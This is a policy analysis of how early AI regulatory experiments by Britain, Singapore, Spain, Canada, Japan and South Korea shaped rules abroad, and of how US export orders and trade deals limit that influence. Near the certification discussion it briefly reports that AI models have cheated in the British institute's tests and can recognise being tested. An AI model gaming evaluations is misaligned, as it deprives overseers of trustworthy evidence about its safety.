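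British practice has not clearly influenced reporting duties abroad. The AI Act's duty dates from the deal reached under Spain's presidency, and the Seoul promises focused on risks that a company foresees and included little on what it must tell a government after an accident. The experiments have had no demonstrable effect on the strictness of reporting rules abroad, but they may contribute to stricter rules in Britain.

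### The power to halt, and penalties

Only the EU can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a frontier model because of systemic risk. California can fine a developer for breaking SB 53, but it can't use that law to keep a dangerous model off the market.

New York nearly went further. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban, even though many of the companies concerned had already made a similar promise at Seoul to hold back models whose risks they couldn't control.

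In Britain, calls for such powers have multiplied. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that peers want emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a new oversight body with real powers over the whole AI supply chain, according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026). For now, ministers can only appeal to developers. In October, Narayan told them, "If you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

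The early experiments have had no visible effect on the power to halt developers or on penalties, partly because of their design. Britain's institute, Singapore's testing programmes and Spain's sandbox all relied on companies choosing to take part, so they produced no experience of stopping an unwilling developer. Sandboxes can even soften penalties. Under the AI Act, a participant that follows its sandbox plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith is exempt from administrative fines. That exemption doesn't help frontier model developers much, but it shows the kind of incentive that attracts volunteers.

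### Voluntary programmes as a reason not to legislate

A voluntary programme can also keep rules weak by giving ministers something to point to when people ask for a law. Britain offers several examples.

In April 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the government should require independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that Britain prefers to regulate most AI systems at the point of use, and that the institute's role is to gather evidence for government decisions. A month later an MP asked for enforceable international standards instead of non-binding agreements. In a reply published in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister listed existing regulation, new powers over chatbots, the institute's work and "some voluntary requirements on top of that".

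The government had earlier promised binding rules for the most powerful models. In a January 2026 House of Lords debate, one speaker praised the institute as a safety check that didn't stunt innovation, but complained that the promised regulation had stalled and left companies unsure what to prepare for (Parallel Parliament, 2026). By June, another peer had cited the Ada Lovelace Institute's judgement that the government's approach was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

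This is reasonable evidence that the institute made it easier to put off a law, but weaker evidence that it caused the delay. Ministers also wanted economic growth and good relations with Washington, and they gave other reasons for not legislating. Breese reports that at the Labour conference in autumn 2026, Narayan said copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain and that he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A technology lawyer she quotes called the copyright claim an overstatement, since a developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the owners rather than a ban.

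Gathering evidence first is defensible, because a law written in 2023 might have locked in tests that models now pass easily or cheat on. But this justifies waiting only until the government knows enough to write a useful rule, and by the end of 2025 the institute had two years of test results.

The government's tone changed within weeks. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) told the Commons committee that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". By 12 October, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to legislate "wherever necessary", but not to rely on law alone. When Burnham set out his principles in November, he drew on the letter from the institute's directors and his own talks with leading laboratories. He said some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed.

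Britain's institute therefore served first as an argument for waiting and later as a source of evidence for acting. Canada fared worse because the law meant to replace its voluntary code never passed.

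## How can larger powers and AI companies limit this influence?

Any British or Canadian law on frontier models will apply mostly to products built in the United States and China. The developers decide where to release a model and who gets access first, and in 2026 the American government began to make some of those decisions for them. A mid-sized state can therefore lose influence even if its own policies stay the same.

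Middle powers depend on others for more than AI models. Chatham House found that they are short of nearly everything they would need to build leading AI themselves, including talent, data, raw materials and chips. It concludes that most countries can't become fully independent in technology, though they can gain some control and leverage. Even the United States and China rely on foreign suppliers.

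### The export ban of June 2026

The clearest example came on 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic launched its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The US Commerce Department told the company to keep both from every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) adds that the order explicitly covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't easily sort its customers by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

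The ban also shut out cyber defenders in partner countries, as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out. The Commerce Department lifted it after less than three weeks. While it was in force, the White House asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

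| Date in 2026 | American decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Bar foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Anthropic disables both models for all customers |
| 25 June (reported) | Ask OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | Government-approved partners would come first |
| 30 June | Lift the June ban | Foreigners may use both models again |
| 24 September (reported) | Ask developers to hold new models back from Britain's institute | The institute has to wait for American tests |
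| 11 October (reported) | Reverse the September request | Developers may share models with Britain early |

None of these decisions seems to have been aimed at British or Canadian policy. According to Stan, an American official described even the September request as the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the British institute, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

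The US government reversed the two strictest decisions within three weeks, so it probably sees some disadvantage in shutting allies out. But access that may disappear for most of a month is of little use to an institute that plans to test a model before release.

### Paris, and the word "safety"

Political pressure is harder to document. In February 2025 Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The same month, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Rachovitsa regards these events as a sharp turn in British policy towards new American priorities (*The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*).

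This is less certain because Britain renamed its institute four months before the United States did, and Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer, cites no American request. British ministers may have wanted to please a new administration in Washington, or they may have wanted the change anyway. A former technology secretary had questioned whether the institute's staff should study bias, discrimination and freedom of expression.

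The new names did come with a narrower agenda. In the British institute's public material, "societal resilience" replaced "societal impacts". NIST, CAISI's parent agency, told partner scientists to drop "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. The British institute still works on persuasion and on AI agents that act without permission, so Rachovitsa overstates this narrowing in claiming that both institutes now study only security risks. But fairness, which matters a great deal in Singapore's toolkit and Canada's Directive, lost two influential supporters.

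Britain and the United States also proposed a new name for the international network of AI safety institutes, but the other members rejected it. The director of South Korea's institute said of the tension, "We are doing science – and safety risks don't suddenly disappear". The United States then took no part in the network's second and third joint tests, though Britain helped lead both.

Later in 2025 the network changed its name after all, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain now coordinates it, according to Greenberg in *AI Security Institute Focuses on AI Measurements and Evaluations*. Dropping the word "safety" probably mattered less than the American absence, since measurement was already most of the network's work and the joint tests went ahead. But American officials have less reason to heed a test method they haven't helped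 to develop, and most of the leading developers are American.

### What the Tech Prosperity Deal asks of Britain

Washington can also apply pressure through trade. On 18 September 2025, during President Trump's state visit, the American and British governments signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, which covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. Only one item concerns AI testing. It commits the two countries' institutes to work towards good practice in measurement and standards, improve their understanding of the most advanced models and exchange staff. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* and the British government describes the institutes' shared mission as "to promote secure AI innovation".

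The institutes' 2024 agreement put more emphasis on safety. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* describes cooperation on research, "safety evaluations, and guidance for AI safety". The AI passage of the 2025 memorandum doesn't contain the word "safety", although the passage on nuclear energy does. The administration said in the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) that the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership.

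The memorandum creates no legal obligations, and either government can leave it. It doesn't require Britain to stop testing models or wait for American approval. It also doesn't promise Britain access to models, so the September 2026 request didn't break any commitment.

Lawyers disagreed about how much this loose text would matter. Hogan Lovells' *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025) stresses that neither government has to change its laws or policies in any specific way. Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption* quotes the promise to advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks" and reports experts' view that the deal could affect how British law develops. Both views can be right, because a British minister who proposed strict duties for developers would not break any promise, but American negotiators could quote the phrase in response.

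The deal's main source of leverage is a condition near the end, under which it takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a wider trade agreement. That progress soon stopped. According to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026), the governments were arguing about American farm products, online safety rules and digital taxes. By February 2026 they were talking again but remained stuck on online safety and Britain's Digital Services Tax, a 2% tax on the revenue that large search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces earn from British users. The United States has threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes, and in August Andy Burnham's government was reportedly willing to "discuss" the British one.

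The disputes that Kirkwood describes do not include AI testing or a law on frontier models. The risk comes from a broader American policy of imposing tariffs in response to foreign taxes and regulations that "discriminate" against American firms. Almost any British obligation on frontier developers would fall mainly on American firms, so the proposed powers over foreign developers that Smith describes could attract the same threat. Trade retaliation against AI safety rules has not happened yet, but ministers have to consider it. Britain has faced tariff threats over the tax since 2020 and still collects it, which is mildly encouraging.

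Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and other companies added their own incentive by announcing £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside the deal, mostly in AI infrastructure. Some of those pledges have since fallen through.

The American government may still want British help with defence even if it restricts British testing. The day before the press revealed the White House's request about the British institute, Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) described a new partnership between the two countries' defence ministries on AI and autonomous systems.

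### How often do companies hold models back?

A developer that dislikes a country's rules can also launch its product there late or not at all. The best evidence on this is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) study that Smith cites against the Cyber Bill. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It records whether each model reached the EU and Britain at the same time as the United States and gives the most likely reason for any delay, based on public sources.

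| Finding | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Releases delayed or withheld, Meta | About 26% | About 15% |
| Longest reported wait for the top-ranked model | 71 days | None |

Europeans waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, but European developers could build on the model from the day of its American launch.

The researchers tentatively identified regulation as the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases. The usual problem was data protection law, especially its rules on training with personal data. Products that handle images, sound or video had more trouble than text products. Britain and the EU have similar data protection laws, so the researchers attribute the higher European figure mostly to tougher enforcement and to regulators' slowness in explaining how the law applies. Nine cases had another main cause, such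 as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

These reasons are educated guesses. A company whose product isn't ready may find it convenient to blame a regulator, and outsiders can seldom check. The percentages also give a minor update the same weight as a flagship model.

Even so, the study gives little support to the fear that a safety law would leave a country without frontier AI. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases, although the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period and nobody could yet enforce them. Delays also became rarer, and in the first five months of 2026 neither Britain nor the EU had to wait for any publicly released model. Companies did offer some models only to selected organisations, and the American export ban followed. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns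 may now be a bigger barrier to European access than European regulation.

This gives ministers less reason to worry that developers will leave the British market over a testing law, but more reason to worry about the US government, which can stop a developer from complying with one.

### America builds its own tests

Britain's institute was valuable to American developers partly because few other governments could examine a frontier model. That advantage is shrinking as the US government expands its own testing through CAISI. In May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and said it had renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

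Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking skills the British institute had measured that April, triggered the administration's interest in reviewing models before release, according to The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI*. America's National Security Agency was already using the model. Schwartz and Palazzolo's *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release* reported that a planned order would give intelligence agencies a part in the reviews. President Trump signed an order in June. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* calls its reviews "nominally voluntary", a reasonable description because the same government had just ordered Anthropic to cut off its foreign users.

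American agencies can use secret intelligence about how attackers work, and they are part of the government that controls exports, so a developer with limited time before a launch has an obvious reason to deal with them first. If their findings stay classified, other countries may learn little from the agencies' tests, and British methods may have no influence on how those tests are done.

TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) reports that, as of August, the American process was due to cover only "closed" models, whose developers keep control of them. That is a large gap, because it excludes open-weight models, including many of the best Chinese ones, which Britain or Singapore can test without permission.

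### Can a mid-sized state certify AI for rival powers?

Rivalry between the United States and China might also make a mid-sized state more valuable. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues this about "technological swing states", countries with technical skill and enough freedom to deal with both powers.

The argument starts from the difficulty of explaining AI. Even someone with a complete copy of a large model may be unable to say what caused a particular answer, and companies and governments have commercial and military reasons for secrecy. Regulators therefore rely on procedures such as audits, test records and certificates. Medicines regulators similarly approve a drug based on clinical trials without fully understanding how the drug works. Authority then passes to whoever runs procedures that others trust. Since the United States and China can't credibly verify each other's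 claims about AI, a competent third country could check them for both.

Suppose the two powers agreed not to release any model that could help an amateur make a certain virus. Neither would let the other's experts examine its unreleased models. A laboratory in Singapore might test both countries' models and tell each government only whether the other's models had passed.

Tran studies South Korea, Singapore and India, which all have real influence, but none of them has done anything like this. South Korea's influence came from making more than 60% of the world's memory chips. When the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China, Seoul obtained waivers for Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories there, though by mid-2025 the Trump administration was hinting that it might cancel them. Singapore wrote frameworks and worked with both sides on standards, but its AI Verify framework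 doesn't certify that a system is safe. India relied on diplomacy, using its 2023 presidency of the G20 to turn discussion of AI towards development and inclusion. Tran presents the paper as an initial exploration and doesn't claim that a central position automatically gives a state leverage.

The premises also look weaker after the events of 2026. A certifier needs access to unreleased models. The White House was reluctant to let Britain, one of its closest allies, see new American models early, so it would hardly be more willing to show them to a country that planned to report on them to Beijing.

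The certifier also needs both sides' trust, which can conflict with its need for access. Britain shares intelligence with the United States, which helps it gain access but would make it hard to persuade China to accept its verdict. Singapore would be more acceptable to both. Rachovitsa says Singapore's institute has partnerships that give it access to some developers' models, but certifying a model to a rival power would require much more than permission to test it.

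The United States and China also do not always need an intermediary. American testers can download many Chinese models and examine them directly, as CAISI did with Kimi K3, and the two governments discuss AI with each other. An intermediary would be most useful for closed or unreleased models, but those would also be the hardest for it to obtain.

Another problem with the comparison to medicine is that a drug can't recognise that it is in a trial, whereas AI models have cheated in the British institute's tests. If a model passed testing in Singapore and later proved dangerous, the certifier would lose the reputation that the arrangement depends on.

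A more modest version of the idea is easier to defend. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Britain's institute could be an "honest broker" on technical questions because neither AI superpower created it. They want it to work with ARIA, the British agency that funds high-risk research, to study verification and ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions. Better verification tools could one day let rivals check an agreement while revealing less about their models. Those tools don't exist yet, and so far mid-sized states have been more successful as hosts, as Singapore was in April 2025, than as inspectors.

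### Pooling tests, promises and computers

The usual advice to mid-sized states is to work together so that they can keep some choice over the technology, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). They have tried this mostly through joint testing and joint declarations.

The international network has produced the most, with at least three joint tests and some published agreement on methods. Its members have pooled expertise but not access to models, so a country with no early access of its own doesn't gain any by joining.

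Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October 2026, two days after the *Telegraph* reported that Washington had backed down. They agreed to exchange information regularly on what frontier models can do, new risks and testing methods. They can share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) says the governments are only "exploring" more ambitious steps, such as staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. If they do coordinate, Canada's small institute could learn from British testers without first having to win over every developer itself.

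Canada has also looked for a larger group of countries to work with. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, brought together like-minded ministers on 18 September, and three days later Prime Minister Mark Carney signed a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" at the United Nations. On 9 November, Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed a declaration known as the Paris Call, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral.

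In the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), the signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. A small country could then compare models it had never tested. This is the most useful promise in any of these agreements, and two of the leading American developers have signed the declaration.

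The absentees are nearly as important. Britain, the United States, Google, Meta and xAI were not among the first signatories, though others can still join. Without Britain, the group lacks the mid-sized state with the most experience of testing frontier models. The declaration also commits signatories to safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, but it does not specify which country's authority applies when a Californian company sells a model in Norway. In early December the declaration was less than a month old, too new to judge whether the signatories will keep their promises.

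iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that G7 leaders have discussed a "trusted partners" scheme. If it covered early access to models, it could protect allies from another sudden ban, though the United States would still have the strongest say over whom to trust.

Shared computing has produced the least. Under the Tech Prosperity Deal, British and American scientists were to gain computing time through the two countries' public research resources, but the deal commits no money and has stalled. Most new capacity in Britain depends on private investors. Chatham House reports that the government's AI plan prompted commitments of more than £14 billion in inward investment. Foreign-owned data centres give British researchers and companies more computers nearby but leave them dependent on foreign firms.

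Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest relying less on early access. Britain's private industry for testing and checking AI systems already employs about 12,500 people and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. They propose that the institute help set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and that Britain's national accreditation service certify the firms able to meet them. A power company could then refuse to buy a model unless one of those firms had tested it, so a developer that refused testing would lose the sale.

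## Would these states have had the same influence without experimenting early?

People study Spain, Singapore, Britain and Canada because they acted early on AI and have had some visible influence. A group chosen that way can't establish that acting early increases a country's influence. A fairer test would also include countries that had influence without an early pilot, and countries whose early pilots had little visible effect abroad.

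Early experiments look useful for gaining influence, but not necessary. Japan persuaded leading AI developers to report on a voluntary code, mainly because it chaired the G7 in the right year. By contrast, several governments in Latin America and Africa planned or opened AI sandboxes, but there is little sign that anyone abroad has copied them.

### What four countries can't show

By February 2025, the Datasphere Initiative had identified more than 60 sandboxes for AI, data and other technology worldwide, according to the OECD. Suppose that six of 60 governments with sandboxes went on to influence another country's rules. Someone who studied only those six would find an early experiment every time and might conclude that experiments work, but the success rate would be only 10%. If ten of 100 governments without sandboxes also had influence, their rate would be the same. Sandboxes would have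 made no difference on average, even if all six success stories were accurate.

A government that can pay for a pilot usually also has skilled officials, good universities and diplomats whom other countries listen to. Those advantages could bring influence with or without the pilot, which creates a selection problem.

Comparing the four main countries helps a little in answering this question. Canada's Directive and Spain's sandbox had much less traceable effect abroad than Singapore's framework or Britain's testing, so acting early is not enough by itself.

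### Japan and the Hiroshima Process

The G7 chair rotates in a fixed order, and by luck Japan's turn came in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. Japan used the position to start the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. It had no early experiment comparable to Spain's sandbox, and its AI safety institute opened only in 2024.

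Japan and its partners agreed the text of the code first and experimented afterwards. In 2024, after Italy took over the chair, the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor the code. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*, the OECD tested a draft reporting form that summer with 20 organisations from ten countries, including Spain, Britain and Canada.

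The finished form appeared in February 2025. Organisations use it to describe how they assess risks, report incidents and share information. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists 13 companies that promised to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Seven of the 13 were Japanese. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

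The OECD launched a new version of the form in May 2026, while France chaired the G7. In its announcement, the OECD (2026) names more than 50 organisations that promised to use the new form, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Anthropic is not on the list, though it can still submit a report at any time. French organisations are prominent, including Capgemini, Criteo and RATP, which runs the Paris metro. Companies seem to respond partly to their own government's enthusiasm.

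The new form is simpler, to attract smaller organisations, and a preparatory school has signed up. This makes the scheme broader but doesn't put much more pressure on frontier developers.

It is hard to tell whether the reports have changed anything, because organisations describe their own practices. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that taking part doesn't amount to OECD certification. According to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025), the OECD's analysis of the first round found that many participants were developing more sophisticated evaluation methods. That finding also has a selection problem, because a company with poor methods has little reason to volunteer. A summary from UDLAP, a Mexican university, recommends making the reports easier to compare and separating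 what organisations do from what they intend to do.

The Hiroshima code has more documented use abroad than Canada's Directive. Leading American developers have reported on how they apply it, and Singapore has aligned its testing toolkit with the code. Canada had published its Directive four years earlier and had a seat in the G7, but it wasn't chairing the group when members wanted a code.

### South Korea's summit and its law

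South Korea's clearest influence on frontier AI came from co-hosting the 2024 Seoul summit, where companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The National Assembly passed the country's AI Basic Act later, in December 2024, with 260 votes from the 264 members present, according to the Korean news report *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다* (이, 2026). The Act took effect on 22 January 2026.

Its frontier duties apply to a system that meets three criteria, which the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, an American government guide, lists:

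- training that used more than 10^26 operations
- state-of-the-art technology
- a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights

The operator of such a system has to identify, assess and reduce its risks. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Cooley, 2026), a law firm's summary, adds that operators may have to report the results to the science ministry. The law also covers foreign systems that affect Korean users, and large foreign companies with no office in the country may need a local representative.

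*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials called the country's legal safety duties for frontier AI the world's first. But the EU's duties for the most capable models had applied since August 2025, and California's law had taken effect three weeks before South Korea's. The Korean threshold also matches the one President Biden used in 2023, so the number probably came from the United States.

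Korea's enforcement is very light. In January 2026 the government believed that no model in Korea or abroad met the frontier criteria. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and it applies only if a company ignores an order to correct a breach. California can fine a company fifty times as much for one violation. The Korean ministry has also postponed most investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases such as loss of life.

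For now, officials mostly answer questions. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports that the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries by late September, including 212 about transparency duties such as labelling AI-generated content.

Some basic questions about the Act remain open. At a seminar in November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won described a bank that builds its own AI to assess loan applications. The bank could argue that it provides loans rather than AI, and so has no duty to tell applicants about the system (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). Legislators are already trying to change the Act, with nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One would let the government designate models that threaten national security and manage their risks.

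There is no documented case yet of another government copying the Act. Its direct effect abroad depends on Korea's market, because a developer that wants Korean customers has to follow Korean law. Korea has used sandboxes too, but neither the summit nor the Act is known to have resulted from one.

### Sandboxes with little visible effect abroad

The best comparison on the other side is *Regulatory sandboxes for AI in the majority world* (Guio Español and Koenig, 2025), which examines six planned or operating sandboxes outside the EU. The authors worked from public documents. (Guio Español led Colombia's AI strategy, so he is close to one of the cases.)

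- **Colombia** tested how developers could build privacy into AI systems from the start. The work contributed to the country's first official guidelines on data protection and AI, in 2024.
- **Brazil's** data protection authority wants participants to explain how their algorithms work, but recognises that trade secrets may stop them.
- **Mauritius** wants regulators to learn by working directly with the technology. It has also issued guidance on using AI in government.
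- **Mexico** held round tables with the British embassy, which led to a report on how to design a sandbox.
- **Rwanda** expects its sandbox to make later AI rules easier to introduce.
- **Thailand** specifies what participants must report, and lets them help set the conditions of each test.

Guio Español and Koenig found no final report from any of the six. They also found no sandbox that tried different rules and compared the results, so they suggest that "experiential learning initiatives" may be a better description than "experiments". The learning may still be valuable at home, as Colombia's guidelines suggest, but a foreign official has little to copy until somebody publishes the results.

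The study doesn't identify another country that adopted one of these designs. This is weak evidence that none did, because the study examined what regulators learn, not whom they influence. A neighbouring regulator could have borrowed from Colombia's guidelines without any researcher noticing.

The documented influence is on these countries rather than by them, and much of it comes from Britain. A British government fund helped pay for the Mexican project. In Brazil, *How to Structure an Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandbox?* (Alves, 2025) offers a practical guide based on British experience, including the sandbox run by Britain's data protection regulator.

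Norway is harder to classify. Its data protection authority has run an AI sandbox since 2021, helping organisations apply privacy law to their projects, and publishes reports on the finished ones. Slides from the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA) include Norway among their examples of sandboxes. Other regulators have evidently heard of Norway's sandbox, but the slides don't show whether any of them used its methods, and Norway shouldn't count as a failure just because that evidence is missing.

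Some early movers may have little influence because they never sought it. Denmark developed an extensive national AI strategy early but has made only limited efforts internationally, according to Heijmans and colleagues.

### The cases compared

A dash means that published accounts give no clear answer.

| Country | Early experiment | Money and staff | Seat in a rule-making body | Access to developers | Reusable output | Documented uptake abroad |
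|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2019, 2022 | — | Led ASEAN drafting; ISO/IEC | Some | Framework, test software | ASEAN guide |
| United Kingdom | 2023 | £66 million a year, 100+ technical staff | G7 | Early access to many frontier models | Inspect | Evaluators in several countries |
| Spain | 2022–2026 | About €4.3 million planned | EU | Providers of twelve systems | Guides, checklists | Weak traces in EU sandbox rules |
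| Canada | 2019 | — | G7 | Not needed for the Directive | Open-licence questionnaire | Mentions, no clear copies |
| Japan | None comparable | — | G7 chair, 2023 | Through the G7 and OECD | Code of conduct | Company reports, Singapore's crosswalk |
| South Korea | None comparable | — | Summit co-host, 2024 | Promises at Seoul | Summit text, law | Seoul promises; none for the Act |
| Colombia | By 2024 | — | OECD | — | Guidelines | None documented |
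| Brazil | By 2023 | — | G20 | — | No final report | None documented |
| Mauritius | From 2021 | — | African Union | — | Guidance | None documented |
| Mexico | By 2024 | Some British funding | G20, OECD | — | Design report | None documented |
| Rwanda | — | — | African Union | — | No final report | None documented |
| Thailand | — | — | ASEAN | — | No final report | None documented |
| Norway | From 2021 | — | OECD | — | Project reports | Unclear |

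The table's gaps under money and staff are a serious weakness. Money may explain both why a country could experiment and why others paid attention, and the table can't separate the effect of money from the effect of experimenting early.

### Four rival explanations

EU membership explains some of the spread of sandboxes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* attributes their recent popularity partly to the AI Act's requirement for national sandboxes. Membership also gave Spain a turn in the Council presidency. But it can't explain the influence of Singapore or Japan, or of Britain, which left the EU before founding its institute.

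**An alliance with the United States** is too common among these countries to explain much. Spain, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Norway are all formal allies, and their results vary widely. Close ties probably helped Britain get early access to American models, but they didn't protect allies from the June 2026 export ban. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) reports that Ha Jung-woo, a senior Korean AI official, cited the ban as a warning that such controls could return at any time.

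**Local talent and companies** matter more for some kinds of influence than others. Britain could not have tested frontier models without experts from the leading laboratories, and Japanese companies made up more than half of the first pledges to report on the Hiroshima code. But Canada's Directive spread very little, even though the country has famous AI scientists. To write useful guidance, a government needs good officials but not a domestic frontier developer.

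**Hosting a summit or chairing a group** is the most serious rival explanation. A host can choose the subject, circulate a draft and set a deadline, as Japan did at the G7 and Britain and South Korea did in Seoul. Heijmans and colleagues credit the Netherlands with a leading position on military AI, and it co-hosted the first international summit on the subject in The Hague in 2023. Even Singapore's best result partly fits this explanation, because it hosted the February 2024 meeting where ASEAN's ministers launched the guide.

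Hosts can still fail to win agreement, as France did when Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris summit's statement. Hosting also doesn't explain why people outside Britain use Inspect, which evaluators can download without attending a summit.

ASEAN offers the most informative comparison, since all its members could take part when the group wanted a guide to AI governance. Singapore, which had spent five years developing a framework, led the drafting and got its definitions into the text. Thailand, also a member, has no comparable contribution on record. This doesn't rule out Singapore's wealth and expertise as the real cause of its influence, but it shows that membership alone was not enough.

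### What the documented cases have in common

In the well-documented cases where others adopted a country's work, the country had usually published something they could use immediately, such as a text, a form or a piece of software. When the work was a text, the country also had access to a forum that was about to reach an agreement. Singapore led the drafting at ASEAN, Japan chaired the G7, and the Council of Europe invited Britain's Alan Turing Institute to propose a method for assessing AI's effects on human rights.

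An early experiment is one way for a state to have a text ready, along with people who understand it. Japan did this without an early experiment. Canada had the text and even an open licence, but no forum was looking for rules on automated government decisions when Canada had the most to offer.

Thirteen cases can't prove that these conditions cause influence. Early experimentation and the four rival explanations are five yes-or-no factors that can combine in 32 ways, so most combinations have no example here. The countries with documented influence are also mostly richer than those without it, and their documents are easier to find in English. Some of the newer sandboxes have had little time to influence anyone.

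### What would settle the question?

Drafting records would help most in testing individual claims of influence. Successive drafts of the Commission's sandbox regulation, with each government's comments attached, could show whether its line on novel compliance measures appeared just after Spain proposed the idea. If the line was already in a draft from before Spain's proposal, the claim that Spain prompted it would fail.

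Comparing texts from many jurisdictions would address the selection problem. Researchers could collect AI guidance from every government that has published any, including those nobody suspects of copying, and search it for unusual features, such as Singapore's phrase "over the loop" or Canada's 15% deduction for good mitigation. They would also need to include OECD and EU documents to identify cases in which two governments had copied the same source. They could then compare how often early and later documents were reused, instead of relying on a handful of success stories.

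Interviews with drafters could reveal influence that doesn't show in the wording. Before naming any country, the interviewer should ask which foreign examples the drafters consulted, because people tend to agree politely that a well-known model was helpful. It would be just as important to interview officials who studied a foreign trial and rejected it, as Morocco's central bank did with fintech sandboxes.

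The G7 chair and the EU Council presidency rotate in an order fixed in advance, so a government's turn doesn't depend on whether it has run a good pilot. This gives researchers something close to a natural experiment. They could compare what successive chairs persuaded others to adopt and check whether those that had already run a pilot did better.
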